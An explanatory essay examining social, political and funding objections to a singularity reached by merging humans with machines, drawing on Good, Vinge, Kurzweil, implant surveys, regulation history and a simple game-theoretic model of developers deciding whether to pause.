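# Social, political and funding objections to a technological singularity reached by merging humans with machines

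## The singularity, its two routes, and what a social objection claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life beyond prediction. Most writers on the subject expect an intelligence greater than any human's to drive the change. Some expect that intelligence to come from AI systems that design better AI systems, and others from people who merge their brains and bodies with machines.

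Some objections to the idea of merging people with machines are social, political and financial rather than technical. Critics argue that people want different things and live under very different conditions, that scientists pursue scattered projects, that companies and armed forces spend their money elsewhere, and that a handful of people control the research that does go on. Whether any of these points counts against a singularity depends a good deal on what the forecaster meant by the word.

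### Three writers, three singularities

The statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines alone in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and he thought human survival depended on building one early. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. The new machine would also be a better designer, so the gap would widen with each generation. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more probable than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built before the twentieth century ended, but none was. He expected these machines to design all their successors, so in his account people only have to build the first one, and they remain unchanged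 themselves.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) applied the word "singularity" to the arrival of any intelligence greater than human, and he saw four ways it might arrive. A computer could become superhumanly intelligent. A large network, together with its users, could "wake up". Interfaces between people and computers could become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman. Or biologists could improve the human intellect directly. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge defined the event by a limit on foresight. Once greater minds drive progress, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Fast progress without superhuman minds would not qualify, and would only produce a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

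In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a period. He argues that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, and that before the middle of this century growth will look vertical to anyone with an unaided brain, though the curve will stay continuous and the growth rates finite. He thinks it is difficult, but not impossible, to describe what lies beyond. He defines the singularity partly by the merger of humans with machines, calling it "the culmination of the merger of our biological thinking and existence with our technology", after which no distinction between human and machine will remain.

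Suppose that AI systems redesign themselves for ten years and become far more capable than people, and that nobody has an implant. Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity have both happened. Whether Kurzweil would count this as the singularity is harder to guess. No brain has merged with a machine, but Kurzweil also writes that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will carry on human civilization. On that broad reading, almost any outcome with clever machines counts as a merger, even if critics are right that people will refuse implants. The social objections apply only if "merger" means what most readers take it to mean, which is machines joined to living human brains and bodies.

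### AI or IA?

Amnon Eden (2016) tried to sort out these usages in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think-tank Sapience Project. He concluded that in careful accounts of the singularity, some quantity accelerates, history goes through a discontinuity, and superintelligence appears. But the accounts describe two very different scenarios: either the superintelligence is artificial, or it belongs to people whose biology has merged with technology through intelligence amplification (IA). Eden left open the question "AI or IA?", a phrase he credits to George Dvorsky. The two scenarios can be called the "machine route" and the "merger route".

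Vinge used "intelligence amplification" (IA) for much more than implants. He included teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, software that helps a group think well together, and the internet as a joint tool of humans and machines. He remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Someone who works all day with an AI assistant is therefore an example of IA in Vinge's sense, but not of a merger in Kurzweil's usual sense. Vinge also thought IA was very likely the easier road to superhuman intelligence, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans.

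Direct links to the brain were one part of Vinge's programme, and he acknowledged that faster links would be much harder to build. Even a slow link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and because people learn flexibly, surgeons might not need to choose the target neurons very precisely. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would need to know the fine-scale architecture of vision and place an enormous web of electrodes exactly. He thought that adding a fast channel in addition to the brain's existing paths was "vastly more intractable". He suggested experiments on animal embryos, with the electrode grid in place while the brain was still forming. The merger route, as Kurzweil describes it, needs this kind of extra channel.

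Eden observes that writers usually portray the artificial scenario as a dystopia and the human one as a utopia. Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be the safer option, but he could not convince himself that it was. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", and Vinge suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human mind with a core of "fang and talon".

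The two scenarios do not exclude each other, and Eden pictures them as a race. This matters for the objections because an obstacle that stops people from merging with machines still leaves the other scenario possible.

### Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil draws on both routes. He expects machines to repeatedly improve their own designs, too quickly for unaided people to follow, and people to keep up by putting machines inside their bodies. These machines would be nanobots, robots measured in millionths of a metre. Billions of them in the brain's capillaries would interact with neurons, create virtual reality from within the nervous system and extend the person's intelligence. Kurzweil argues that the machine part of this intelligence must come to predominate, because its power at least doubles each year while the capacity of the biological part is effectively fixed.

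He predicted that supercomputers would have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by 2010 and personal computers by 2020, with effective software models of it following by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, he expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must be indistinguishable from a person. He also expected nanotechnology to mature in that decade, with devices that could make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials. This would make it practical for the first time to put nanobots in the bloodstream.

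Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045 by comparing the capacity of computers with that of human brains. He estimates that one brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so ten billion people perform about 10²⁶. He expects $1,000 to buy that much computing capacity by the mid-2040s, and he assumes that the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times as much money. Each year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains today.

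Kurzweil bases the 2045 date on the growth of computing capacity, all of which he calls a "nonbiological portion of our intelligence", wherever it is located. His calculation does not include implants or people's consent to them, so the date would stand even if everyone declined to merge. This is awkward for him, since the merger is supposed to be the essence of the singularity, and for his social critics, since evidence about what people will accept does not affect the calculation. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept to his timetable of human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

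### The two routes in late 2026

The machine route has moved quickly, by the laboratories' own figures. Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the number deserves some caution. OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities.

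*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a less favorable outside test, in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Good's loop requires machines that design their successors better than people can. The evidence shows companies handing over a growing share of the work, but it doesn't yet show machines with that ability.

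Some heads of laboratories speak of the singularity in the present tense. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. This description is close to Kurzweil's steepening curve. Vinge's singularity would require much more, including superhuman minds and a point at which existing models of the future no longer work.

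The merger route has advanced much less. A brain-computer interface, or BCI, is a device that records from or stimulates the brain and links it to a computer. Few people have implanted recording devices, and most of them are patients in clinical trials who have lost movement or speech. Electrodes pick up activity from the parts of the brain that control movement, and software turns it into cursor movements, text or a synthetic voice. Other implants stimulate the brain, for example to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Doctors use both kinds to restore or replace a lost function. These devices are much closer to the slow links that Vinge recommended for stroke patients than to a fast extra channel for a healthy brain.

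In 2005 Kurzweil treated computerized neural implants as the starting point from which machine intelligence in the brain would at least double every year. Twenty-one doublings would give roughly a two-millionfold gain by 2026. Nothing like that has happened in anyone's brain, and no nanobots are working in the brain's capillaries. The growth took place in data centres. A defender can reply that people now think with the help of those data centres all day, which is amplification by Vinge's broad measure, but it is hard to see this as the end of the distinction between human and machine.

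### What the objections have in common

The social objections differ in their evidence, but nearly all of them fit one pattern:

1. The merger route leads to a singularity only if society meets a certain condition.
2. Society does not meet that condition, and will not.
3. So the merger route does not lead to a singularity.

Critics differ on what the condition is. Some say that most people must want to merge and be able to afford it, others that scientists must work to a common plan, and others that someone must fund the research for several decades. The argument is valid in every version, so the only question is whether its premises are true.

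The claim that a singularity can happen only if people in general want to merge with machines is a strong one, and neither of the main forecasters sets that condition. Vinge allows for people who remain "unaltered" and hopes they will be treated well. Kurzweil writes a dialogue in which a woman from 2004 asks what happens if she wishes to stay as she is, and a character from 2048 assures her that he will be devoted to her either way. A critic who relies on human differences therefore has to say how many people must take part and why fewer would not be enough.

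The other premise covers the next several decades, but evidence about society comes only from the present or the past. A critic can reasonably project some conditions forward because they change slowly. Research budgets are harder to project because they can change in a year.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion applies to only one route. Vinge offered his list of several paths as a reason for confidence. If each of his four paths had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent. Ruling out one path would lower that only to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. But the paths are not independent, since Vinge thought that three of them depend largely on better computer hardware. A social obstacle to computing in general would therefore reduce the chance of a singularity far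 more than an obstacle to implants would.

### Prevent, delay, redirect, confine

An obstacle can have at least four effects, most of which do not justify calling a singularity implausible. Critics often draw that conclusion simply because an obstacle exists.

Social opposition can prevent a singularity. If every government banned both brain implants in healthy people and AI systems that design AI systems, and the bans held permanently, there would be no singularity by either route. Vinge denied that such bans could hold, because those who would gain from breaking them compete with one another.

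Social friction can delay a singularity. If regulators demanded ten years of safety data for each new generation of implant, the merger would still come, but decades later than forecast. How much a delay matters depends on the growth it interrupts. Kurzweil estimates that the computing power $1,000 buys will rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which is thirty doublings in about fourteen years, or one roughly every six months. If social friction slowed the pace to one doubling a year, his threshold would slip to about 2060. At one every two years, it would slip to about 2090. A critic who establishes the slower pace has refuted the date of 2045, which is worth doing, but hasn't refuted the singularity itself. Only a delay of centuries, or one with no end in sight, comes close to preventing it.

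An obstacle to merging humans with machines can also shift development to the other route. If investors back AI systems and neglect implants, the machine route may reach the singularity first, with human bodies much as they are now. In Eden's terms, the answer to the question would then be "AI". The forecast of a merger would be wrong, but people would still face superintelligence.

A social obstacle can also confine the singularity to a small group. If implants that greatly raise intelligence existed, for example, it might be that only rich people in a few countries could buy them. Vinge's reviewer worried about this kind of elite.

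A singularity that is redirected or confined still happens, so neither possibility shows that a singularity is implausible. Either could show that a particular forecast is wrong about who takes part or what form the change takes. A confined singularity could still meet Kurzweil's definition, which covers human life as a whole, because the lives of people who don't merge can change too. Ten thousand people with superhuman minds would very probably transform life for the rest of humanity.

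## Differences in wealth, values and access

Forecasts of a merger tend to treat "humanity" as if it would make one decision. Some critics deny that humanity can act as one at all, because of social heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people and societies in wealth, values, interests and institutions. Their argument has four steps:

1. Humanity merges with machines only if nearly everyone adopts the technology.
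2. People differ in what they can afford, what they believe and what they want.
3. Falling prices will not remove those differences.
4. So humanity will not make the transition as a whole.

In *After Man?*, Mareile Kaufmann (2017) objects to the singular in "singularity". She interviewed people who work with crime-prediction software. Police officers and programmers chose what data to gather, how to feed it into the software and what form the predictions would take, and these choices helped define which crimes the police focused on. She suggests studying the many "specificities" of technology in particular settings instead of presuming one singularity.

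Her interviews are good evidence that institutions shape what a technology does. They are weaker evidence against a singularity, because a change can take different forms in different places and still be enormous in all of them. Industrialisation, for example, was very uneven but still transformed the world. Gizmodo's sceptical essay *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen* describes how pollution and factory cities wrecked lives in Engels's Manchester, while industry made society as a whole more productive. It considers it only a slight exaggeration to say that "we do not live on the same planet ...".

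In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess questions the assumption that "humanity" shares a single destiny. He thinks Kurzweil treats history as Hegel did, as one orderly process growing towards a fixed end, like an acorn into an oak. Bess argues that nobody inside history could check such a claim, and that people probably have no fixed destiny. If he is right, Kurzweil can't assume that every society will end up in the same place. Societies might still do so because everyone wants a useful product once it is cheap, and Kurzweil relies on this reason when he answers the worry about rich and poor.

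### Kurzweil's answer on rich and poor

Kurzweil writes that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier "and others" found it "terrifying" that the rich might gain advantages through these technologies that the rest of humankind could not get. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he replies that every information technology passes through the same stages. At first it works badly and only an elite can afford it. Then it works a bit better and is merely expensive, later it works well and is inexpensive, and finally it works extremely well and costs almost nothing. He places the mobile phone of 2005 between the last two stages and points out that, a decade earlier, a portable phone in a film showed that the character using it was rich or powerful.

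He also put numbers on it. In 2005 the lag between expensive early versions and cheap, ubiquitous ones was about ten years. He expected it to be five years a decade later, and two to three years after two decades. This follows from his claim that the pace of innovation doubles every ten years, and as a formula it is

lag = 10 × 2^(−(year − 2005)/10) years.

The lag matters because rich people keep upgrading. Suppose a technology doubles in power every year and poor people get each version years late. With a ten-year lag, their version always has about a thousandth of the power of the newest one (2¹⁰ = 1,024). With a lag of two and a half years, it has about a sixth. If power doubled every six months instead, a ten-year lag would leave them with about a millionth. So Kurzweil's answer works well if the lag shrinks, but very badly for any technology whose lag stays at ten years.

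Some of Kurzweil's evidence is strong. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), an earlier reply to Lanier, he noted that speech-recognition software with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, while a much more accurate package with 100,000 words cost $50 in 2001. Software is an easy case, though, because another copy costs almost nothing to make.

His example of AIDS drugs supports his argument less well. The price fell from tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year to nearly a hundred dollars in poor countries, and he concludes that drugs are "essentially an information technology". But he also calls it tragic that rich countries did not do more to share the drugs, and writes that millions of people died as a result. A falling price was therefore not enough, and someone also had to decide to supply people who could not pay the original price.

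### Chatbots and implants against the forecast

Chatbots are perhaps the strongest example in Kurzweil's favour. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. For that date his formula gives a lag of just under three years, so ChatGPT should have been cheap and ubiquitous by late 2025. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users for September 2026. A company's count of its own users deserves some caution, but surveys also show wide use. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 65 per cent of US adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025. Even among adults who were not working, the share was 49 per cent.

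British surveys show a similar spread. More than half of UK adults said in mid-2025 that they had used generative AI in the past year, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*. It adds that people seem to be taking up these tools faster than they took up the web or personal computers. The figures come from a random sample of 3,727 adults, described in Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI*. In the winter of 2025–26, DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, found that use was lowest in North East England, at 51 per cent.

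The forecast did well in two rich countries. Worldwide, 1.2 billion people is about one in seven, which is remarkable after four years but isn't "ubiquitous". ChatGPT skipped the expensive stage because it was free from the first day and ran on phones and networks that had taken decades to spread. Kurzweil could fairly reply that acceleration works this way, with each cheap technology helping the next one spread. But relying on existing networks also means that a person without a connection gains nothing from a free chatbot.

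Brain implants have spread far more slowly. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, first put its chip into a volunteer in early 2024. The formula gives a lag of about 2.7 years from that date, so the implant should have been everywhere by autumn 2026. Infostart's *Csodát tett Elon Musk agychipje a lebénult sportolónál* (2026) counted 21 recipients in January. A defender can reasonably say that Kurzweil's lag starts only when a product goes on sale, but then the years of clinical trials add to the lag, and phones never had to go through such trials.

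The treatment of Sebastian Gomez-Pena, one of Neuralink's British patients, shows where the costs of a brain implant arise. He was a medical student when an accident paralysed him from the neck down. In an operation of almost five hours, a robot placed electrodes about four millimetres deep in the part of his brain that controls hand movement. A computer now uses AI software to interpret the signals, so he can move a cursor by thought.

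An implant's chip and software will probably get cheaper as computing does, but cheaper computing won't lower the price of the operating theatre, the surgical team or the years of check-ups. In a hypothetical case, an implant costs $100,000, of which $20,000 pays for electronics and $80,000 for surgery and care. If the price of the electronics halved every year for ten years, they would cost about $20, and the patient would still pay about $80,020.

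Surgery time also limits how quickly implants could spread. Implanting a billion people over ten years, at five hours each, would take 500 million hours of surgery a year. If each operating theatre ran for 2,000 hours a year, this would require 250,000 theatres doing nothing else. That is physically possible, and robots may well shorten the operation, but implants would still be much harder to distribute than an app.

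The need for surgery also makes it less likely that implants will follow the first of Kurzweil's stages, in which rich people buy early versions that work badly. A bad brain implant can injure its owner, a more serious risk than the nuisance of a bad phone, so even rich people have good reason to wait if they are healthy. The first people to get implants have been patients with severe disabilities, who have far more to gain. Upgrading is also harder, because replacing electrodes requires another operation.

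Kurzweil's answer to much of this concern about rich and poor is that he expects nanobots to reach the brain through the bloodstream, though nobody has built such a device yet. If they worked and needed no surgeon, most of the costs that don't fall with the price of computing would disappear.

### People who can't pay and people who refuse

A lower price helps only people who want the product. Surveys give some idea of how many do, though they concern a device that no healthy person can buy yet.

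For *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), Pew Research Center asked US adults whether they would want a computer chip implant that let them process information better, if it were available to them. Twenty per cent said yes and 78 per cent said no. The question as Pew reports it doesn't mention a price, so most of these refusals probably had little to do with money. When Pew offered two statements about the idea, 63 per cent of respondents, and 81 per cent of the highly religious, chose the one that it "is meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross". More Americans also opposed than favoured implants for searching the internet by thought (42 per cent to 25 per cent), a modest version of what Kurzweil envisions.

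These surveys give little sign that time alone will change people's minds. In Pew Research Center's *Public opinion on the future use of brain implants* (2016), 32 per cent wanted an implant that would greatly improve their ability to concentrate and process information, compared with 20 per cent in the later survey. The two surveys asked different questions, so the fall may not be real, but the figures show no growth in enthusiasm. In the later survey, the youngest and oldest adults were about equally keen after Pew controlled for religious commitment, education and gender.

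A Fortune article made Americans sound much keener on brain implants than Pew's survey did. *Most people say they're cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (Vanian, 2022) reported that six in ten would consider an implant if they could turn it off. In the survey, 59 per cent of 10,260 respondents said that an off switch would make widespread use "more acceptable", which people can believe without wanting an implant themselves.

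YouGov's *Computer chip technology* (2024) reports a survey of between 500 and 2,002 adults in each of 17 countries and territories. Overall, 20 per cent said they would consider having a chip implanted in their brain if the technology reached the market. The share was 11 per cent in the United States and Britain, 35 per cent in Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, and 38 per cent in India. The Indian sample was urban and the Indonesian one was online, so both may overstate the national figure. Still, the differences don't follow wealth as the worry about rich and poor would suggest, since Americans and Britons can afford more than most Indians but were much less interested.

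The British survey *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces* (El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues, 2025) best separates money from other reasons. It questioned 806 adults, most of them from an online panel, between December 2023 and March 2024. The sample was not representative, since two-thirds had degrees and two-thirds were atheists. Where people could choose several answers, the published percentages are shares of answers, so the figures here divide the counts by 806 to give shares of people. If completely paralysed, 78 per cent would consider an implant, while 13 per cent would consider one to improve their memory or attention. Nearly half would consider a device that did not require surgery to improve their memory or attention.

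Asked what would stop them from getting an implant, 67 per cent of respondents named the cost and 74 per cent named the risk of the operation. Only 3 per cent named a lack of support from their religious community, but half of the sample agreed that implants in healthy people are morally wrong. These totals imply that between 17 and 50 per cent named cost and did not agree that such implants are wrong. A lower price might win these people over, though many of them probably also worried about the surgery. Two-thirds of respondents wanted the health service or insurers to pay for medical devices, but only 18 per cent supported this for healthy users, and 57 per cent opposed it. If voters feel the same, healthy people will have to pay for their own implants.

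Much of the reluctance may be about surgery, because people are more open to enhancement when they are asked about it without surgery. In Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues (2026), *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation*, 1,142 Germans each read about one imaginary wearable device. They rated statements such as "If I had access to this technology, I would use it" from 1 to 7, so they didn't have to consider price or surgery. The average was 4.6, a little above the midpoint, but this included devices that restored lost abilities. People were less willing to use devices that improved concentration than devices for sight or hand control, and less willing to use devices that went beyond restoring a lost ability. They also judged these uses less fair and less morally right, and those judgements statistically accounted for the difference in willingness. The study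 can't show that the moral judgement came first, since people who dislike a device for other reasons may also rate it as unfair.

*Human Enhancement Technologies*, an American experiment with 5,556 people, covered several kinds of enhancement technology. About 53 per cent said they would adopt the one described to them. Presenting it as an enhancement instead of a treatment lowered that share by about five percentage points, as much as severe side effects did. These results show moral discomfort, but the five-point drop is much smaller than the widespread refusal in Pew's survey.

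People also use technologies they dislike. In the poll by Rainie and Anderson, 69 per cent of Americans expected AI to weaken bonds between people, and 64 per cent thought it would undermine their sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. About two-thirds had used it that week. If a safe implant that needed no surgery ever went on sale, today's 78 per cent could be a poor guide to what people would do. People might be more careful about starting to use an implant, though, because it is harder to give up than a chatbot.

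### How many people have to merge?

Differences in wealth and values are real, and falling prices do not remove all of them, so the objection depends on its first step, the claim that a singularity requires mass adoption. A defender of the merger can reply that a few adopters would be enough. Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil made mass adoption a condition. Willing candidates don't seem scarce either. The 11 per cent of Americans who told YouGov they would consider an implant correspond to roughly thirty million adults. Many of them would back out before surgery, but even one in a thousand would leave thirty thousand.

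If the first step said "enough people to produce greater-than-human intelligence" instead of "nearly everyone", the argument would no longer show that the singularity will not happen. It would show only that the singularity will not happen to everyone, because some people can't pay and others refuse.

The weaker conclusion still counts against Kurzweil's forecast that no distinction will remain between human and machine, because the forecast fails for as long as large numbers of people stay as they are. Critics can also argue that a small market would slow the technology down. If an implant cost $10 billion to develop, a firm with ten thousand customers would have to charge each of them $1 million to recover that, while a firm with ten million customers could charge $1,000. The lower price requires many more customers than a tiny elite, though not universal adoption.

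Fewer people might refuse to merge once others had done so. Six in ten Americans told Pew Research Center that if brain chips became widespread, most people would feel pressure to get one. An office worker who objects to implants today loses nothing by saying so, but she would find it harder to keep refusing if half of her colleagues had one and worked twice as fast.

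## Public opposition, regulation and the argument from competition

People who dislike merging with machines can refuse an implant themselves and also vote for a government that forbids it to everyone else. Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, warned the speakers at a futurist conference about this in 2002. He complained that they were acting as though the government was no part of their lives. He said most Americans "will not simply sit still" while an elite uploads itself into a "cyberspace paradise", and he expected vehement debate nationwide.

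Fuerth predicted a fight and did not say who would win it. Turning his warning into an objection to the singularity takes a longer argument:

1. Most people will object when a minority sets out to leave ordinary human life behind.
2. In a democracy, their objections will lead to laws against it.
3. Those laws will hold wherever someone could build the technology.
4. So people will not merge with machines.

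The surveys on implants only partly support the claim that most people will object, because someone who refuses an implant may not mind if her neighbour has one. But most of the dispute is about whether the laws would remain effective.

### Kurzweil on regulation and slow institutions

Kurzweil printed and answered Fuerth's warning in *The Singularity Is Near*. He writes that regulation has had "no measurable effect" on the trends he describes, which all continued under extensive regulation. He thinks only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop the economic forces behind them. He also repeats his answer to Lanier, that an elite's head start will not last. He is confident about the debate because people with enhanced intelligence "will be far better debaters".

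His confidence about the debate assumes that enhancement has already happened, but Fuerth was talking about a debate held beforehand, when both sides would have ordinary brains.

The claim about trends is more serious, but it is narrower than it seems. Many of Kurzweil's curves track the price and power of computers, and by 2005 governments had seldom tried to stop the development of faster chips. A curve that stays smooth under light regulation is poor evidence about what a ban would do. It also cannot show how fast the technology would have improved without regulation.

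Kurzweil seems to believe that restrictions can sometimes work. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, notes that Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy had just argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. That advice makes sense only if withholding information can work, at least for a while. Hibbard also notes that Kurzweil's reply to critics addresses only whether regulation will slow technology down, not whether governments should regulate AI.

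Kurzweil responds to a related complaint from Joel Cutcher-Gershenfeld, a researcher at MIT, that institutions which solve one generation's problem become "a drag on innovation" in the next. The American civil service, for example, replaced a corrupt system of party patronage and later became an obstacle itself. Kurzweil replies that institutions have always been slow, so the history he projects from already reflects their slowness. He adds that innovators find ways around them, citing internet telephony, which was then letting callers bypass many telephone regulations.

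Regulation is a bigger threat to the merger route than Kurzweil's example of internet telephony suggests. Internet telephony got around the rules because anyone could install the software at home, whereas a brain implant needs a surgeon, a hospital and a manufacturer, and a regulator can inspect all of them. Patients might travel to a country with looser rules, as some already do for other treatments, but only people who can afford the trip could then merge.

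### Stem cells and cloned babies

Kurzweil's main example of failed regulation is stem-cell research. In 2001 the US government restricted its funding for work on human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue and which researchers usually obtained by destroying embryos. Kurzweil argues that the controversy only accelerated other ways of reaching the same goal, such as turning skin cells directly into other kinds of cell. He also cites a large new research centre at Harvard and a $3 billion bond issue in California.

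Events soon after his book came out fit his argument well. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned mouse skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, and human skin cells followed in 2007. But the American rule only limited federal funding and left the research legal, so private donors, individual states and other countries could carry on. The example shows that a field can survive when one sponsor withdraws, but a ban on the research would be a much harder test.

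Human reproductive cloning comes closer to such a test. After Scottish researchers announced Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, many governments outlawed the cloning of human babies. Almost thirty years later, nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. Technical difficulty is part of the reason, but probably not all of it, because primates can be cloned. In 2018 Chinese researchers reported two healthy cloned monkeys after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. At that success rate, an attempt to clone a child would mean many failed pregnancies. Few people wanted to try, most infertile couples had other treatments, and a country that allowed cloning would have gained no advantage over its rivals.

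A determined researcher can break a ban. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and no rush of imitators followed. A merger of the kind Kurzweil describes would be harder to carry out under a ban, because it needs an industry that openly improves its products every year.

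Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that even Europe was beginning to approve genetically modified foods, which he took as a sign that the benefits of technology overwhelm opposition. Yet European farmers still grow hardly any of these crops, while American farmers grow them on a huge scale. Opposition kept most of the technology out of European fields for two decades, although it did not stop its use elsewhere.

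Like human cloning, putting brain implants in healthy people carries obvious risks, and many people find the idea repugnant. But if an implant made its owner much better at research or at war, a country that banned it might fall behind, which was never a worry with cloned babies. Defenders of the singularity rely mainly on this difference.

### Would someone build it anyway?

Vinge gave the classic version of the argument from competition, which holds that rivalry between firms and states ensures that someone will build any advantageous technology. Advances in automation bring economic, military and "even artistic" advantages, he wrote, so outlawing them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He also expected a machine with built-in rules strict enough to make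 it safe to be less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

Vinge's argument holds only if the technology gives its owner a real advantage, more than one rival can build it, and no one can hold all the rivals back. Human cloning does not meet the first condition. Nuclear weapons gave an enormous advantage, and several states built them. But after eighty years only nine states have them, although many more could probably have made them. The argument correctly predicts that someone would build the bomb, but it gives no reason to expect that nearly everyone who could build it would do so.

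Nick Bostrom (2009) conjectures in *The Future of Humanity* that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. This "technological completion conjecture" does not depend on rivalry. In his view, funding can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but a neglected one will still arrive eventually, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made it so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed".

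Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if a technology is physically possible but too difficult ever to develop, or if people could develop it but never do. Opponents of a merger hope for the second outcome. The conjecture also sets no date, so it is compatible with a delay of centuries. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it. So even if the conjecture is true, people could learn how to merge with machines and decide against it.

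In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe described a mechanism he called "military–economic adaptationism". Societies compete in war and trade, and one that refuses a useful weapon or machine tends to lose ground to those that adopt it, until it copies them or falls under their power. This can happen even if nobody likes the technology. Dafoe offered the mechanism as a foundation for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. But he thought determinism could be right at one scale and wrong at another. For example, a great power that kept out engines for a century would probably lose that status, even though a town can keep out cars for years if its residents want to.

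Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to pass policies that speed up the adoption of technology, because they fear attack or coercion by other countries. If they are right, the pressure to adopt technology varies with world politics. Better relations between rival states would weaken it, and a treaty might do the same. Vinge, by contrast, treated competitiveness as natural to humans, which makes it sound constant.

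Social shaping, the opposite view to determinism, holds that human interests and institutions decide which technologies people build and in what form. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, illustrates it with an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in the politics and technology newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes how the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar thinking to AI. They reject determinism and expect AI to spread slowly because organisations struggle to change. Air traffic controllers, for instance, still rely partly on technology from the middle of the last century. The essay adds that societies fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit from them.

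A laboratory that uses AI to design better AI can adopt its own tools immediately, so slow adoption at airports does not hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that bottlenecks outside the laboratory limit both the building and the use of powerful systems. Whether they are right is an empirical question about AI research that general arguments about determinism can't settle.

### A game with two developers

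A small game shows how strong the pressure to compete has to be. Two developers each decide whether to pause or continue work on a powerful technology. In this invented example, each gets 3 if both pause and 2 if both continue. If only one continues, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Continuing also reduces a developer's payoff by *c*, the harm it expects to suffer from accidents.

| | B pauses | B continues |
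|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A: 3, B: 3 | A: 1, B: 4 − *c* |
| **A continues** | A: 4 − *c*, B: 1 | A: 2 − *c*, B: 2 − *c* |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 − *c* by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 − *c* by continuing. In both cases, A does better to continue only if *c* is below 1. With *c* at 0.5, both developers continue and get 1.5 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had paused. Vinge's argument fits this case well. With *c* at 1.5, each developer does better to pause whatever the other does, so rivalry gives neither a reason to continue.

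The cost *c* includes only what the developer expects to lose. A 5 per cent chance of an accident in which the developer would lose 10 gives a *c* of 0.5, and the developer continues. If everyone else would also lose 1,000 in the same accident, the expected harm to others is 50, but *c* is still 0.5. Laws that make developers pay for the damage they cause would raise *c*, although a bankrupt company can't pay for a catastrophe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls such liability a vital tool but thinks it is not enough on its own.

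Developers may also disagree about the danger. If a cautious developer estimates *c* at 1.5 and a confident one estimates it at 0.5, the cautious one pauses and gets 1, while the confident one continues and expects 3.5. The less worried developer then ends up with the technology.

Verification can help if the developers choose repeatedly, but not if they choose only once. With *c* at 0.5, a developer certain that its rival has paused still gets 3.5 by continuing and only 3 by pausing. When the choice repeats, each developer can promise to pause for as long as the other does. If the payoffs are monthly, a developer that secretly continues gains an extra 0.5 a month until its rival finds out and resumes work, after which it gets 1.5 a month instead of 3. Two months of renewed competition would cancel the 3 points gained from six months of undetected cheating, and faster detection would make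 cheating even less attractive.

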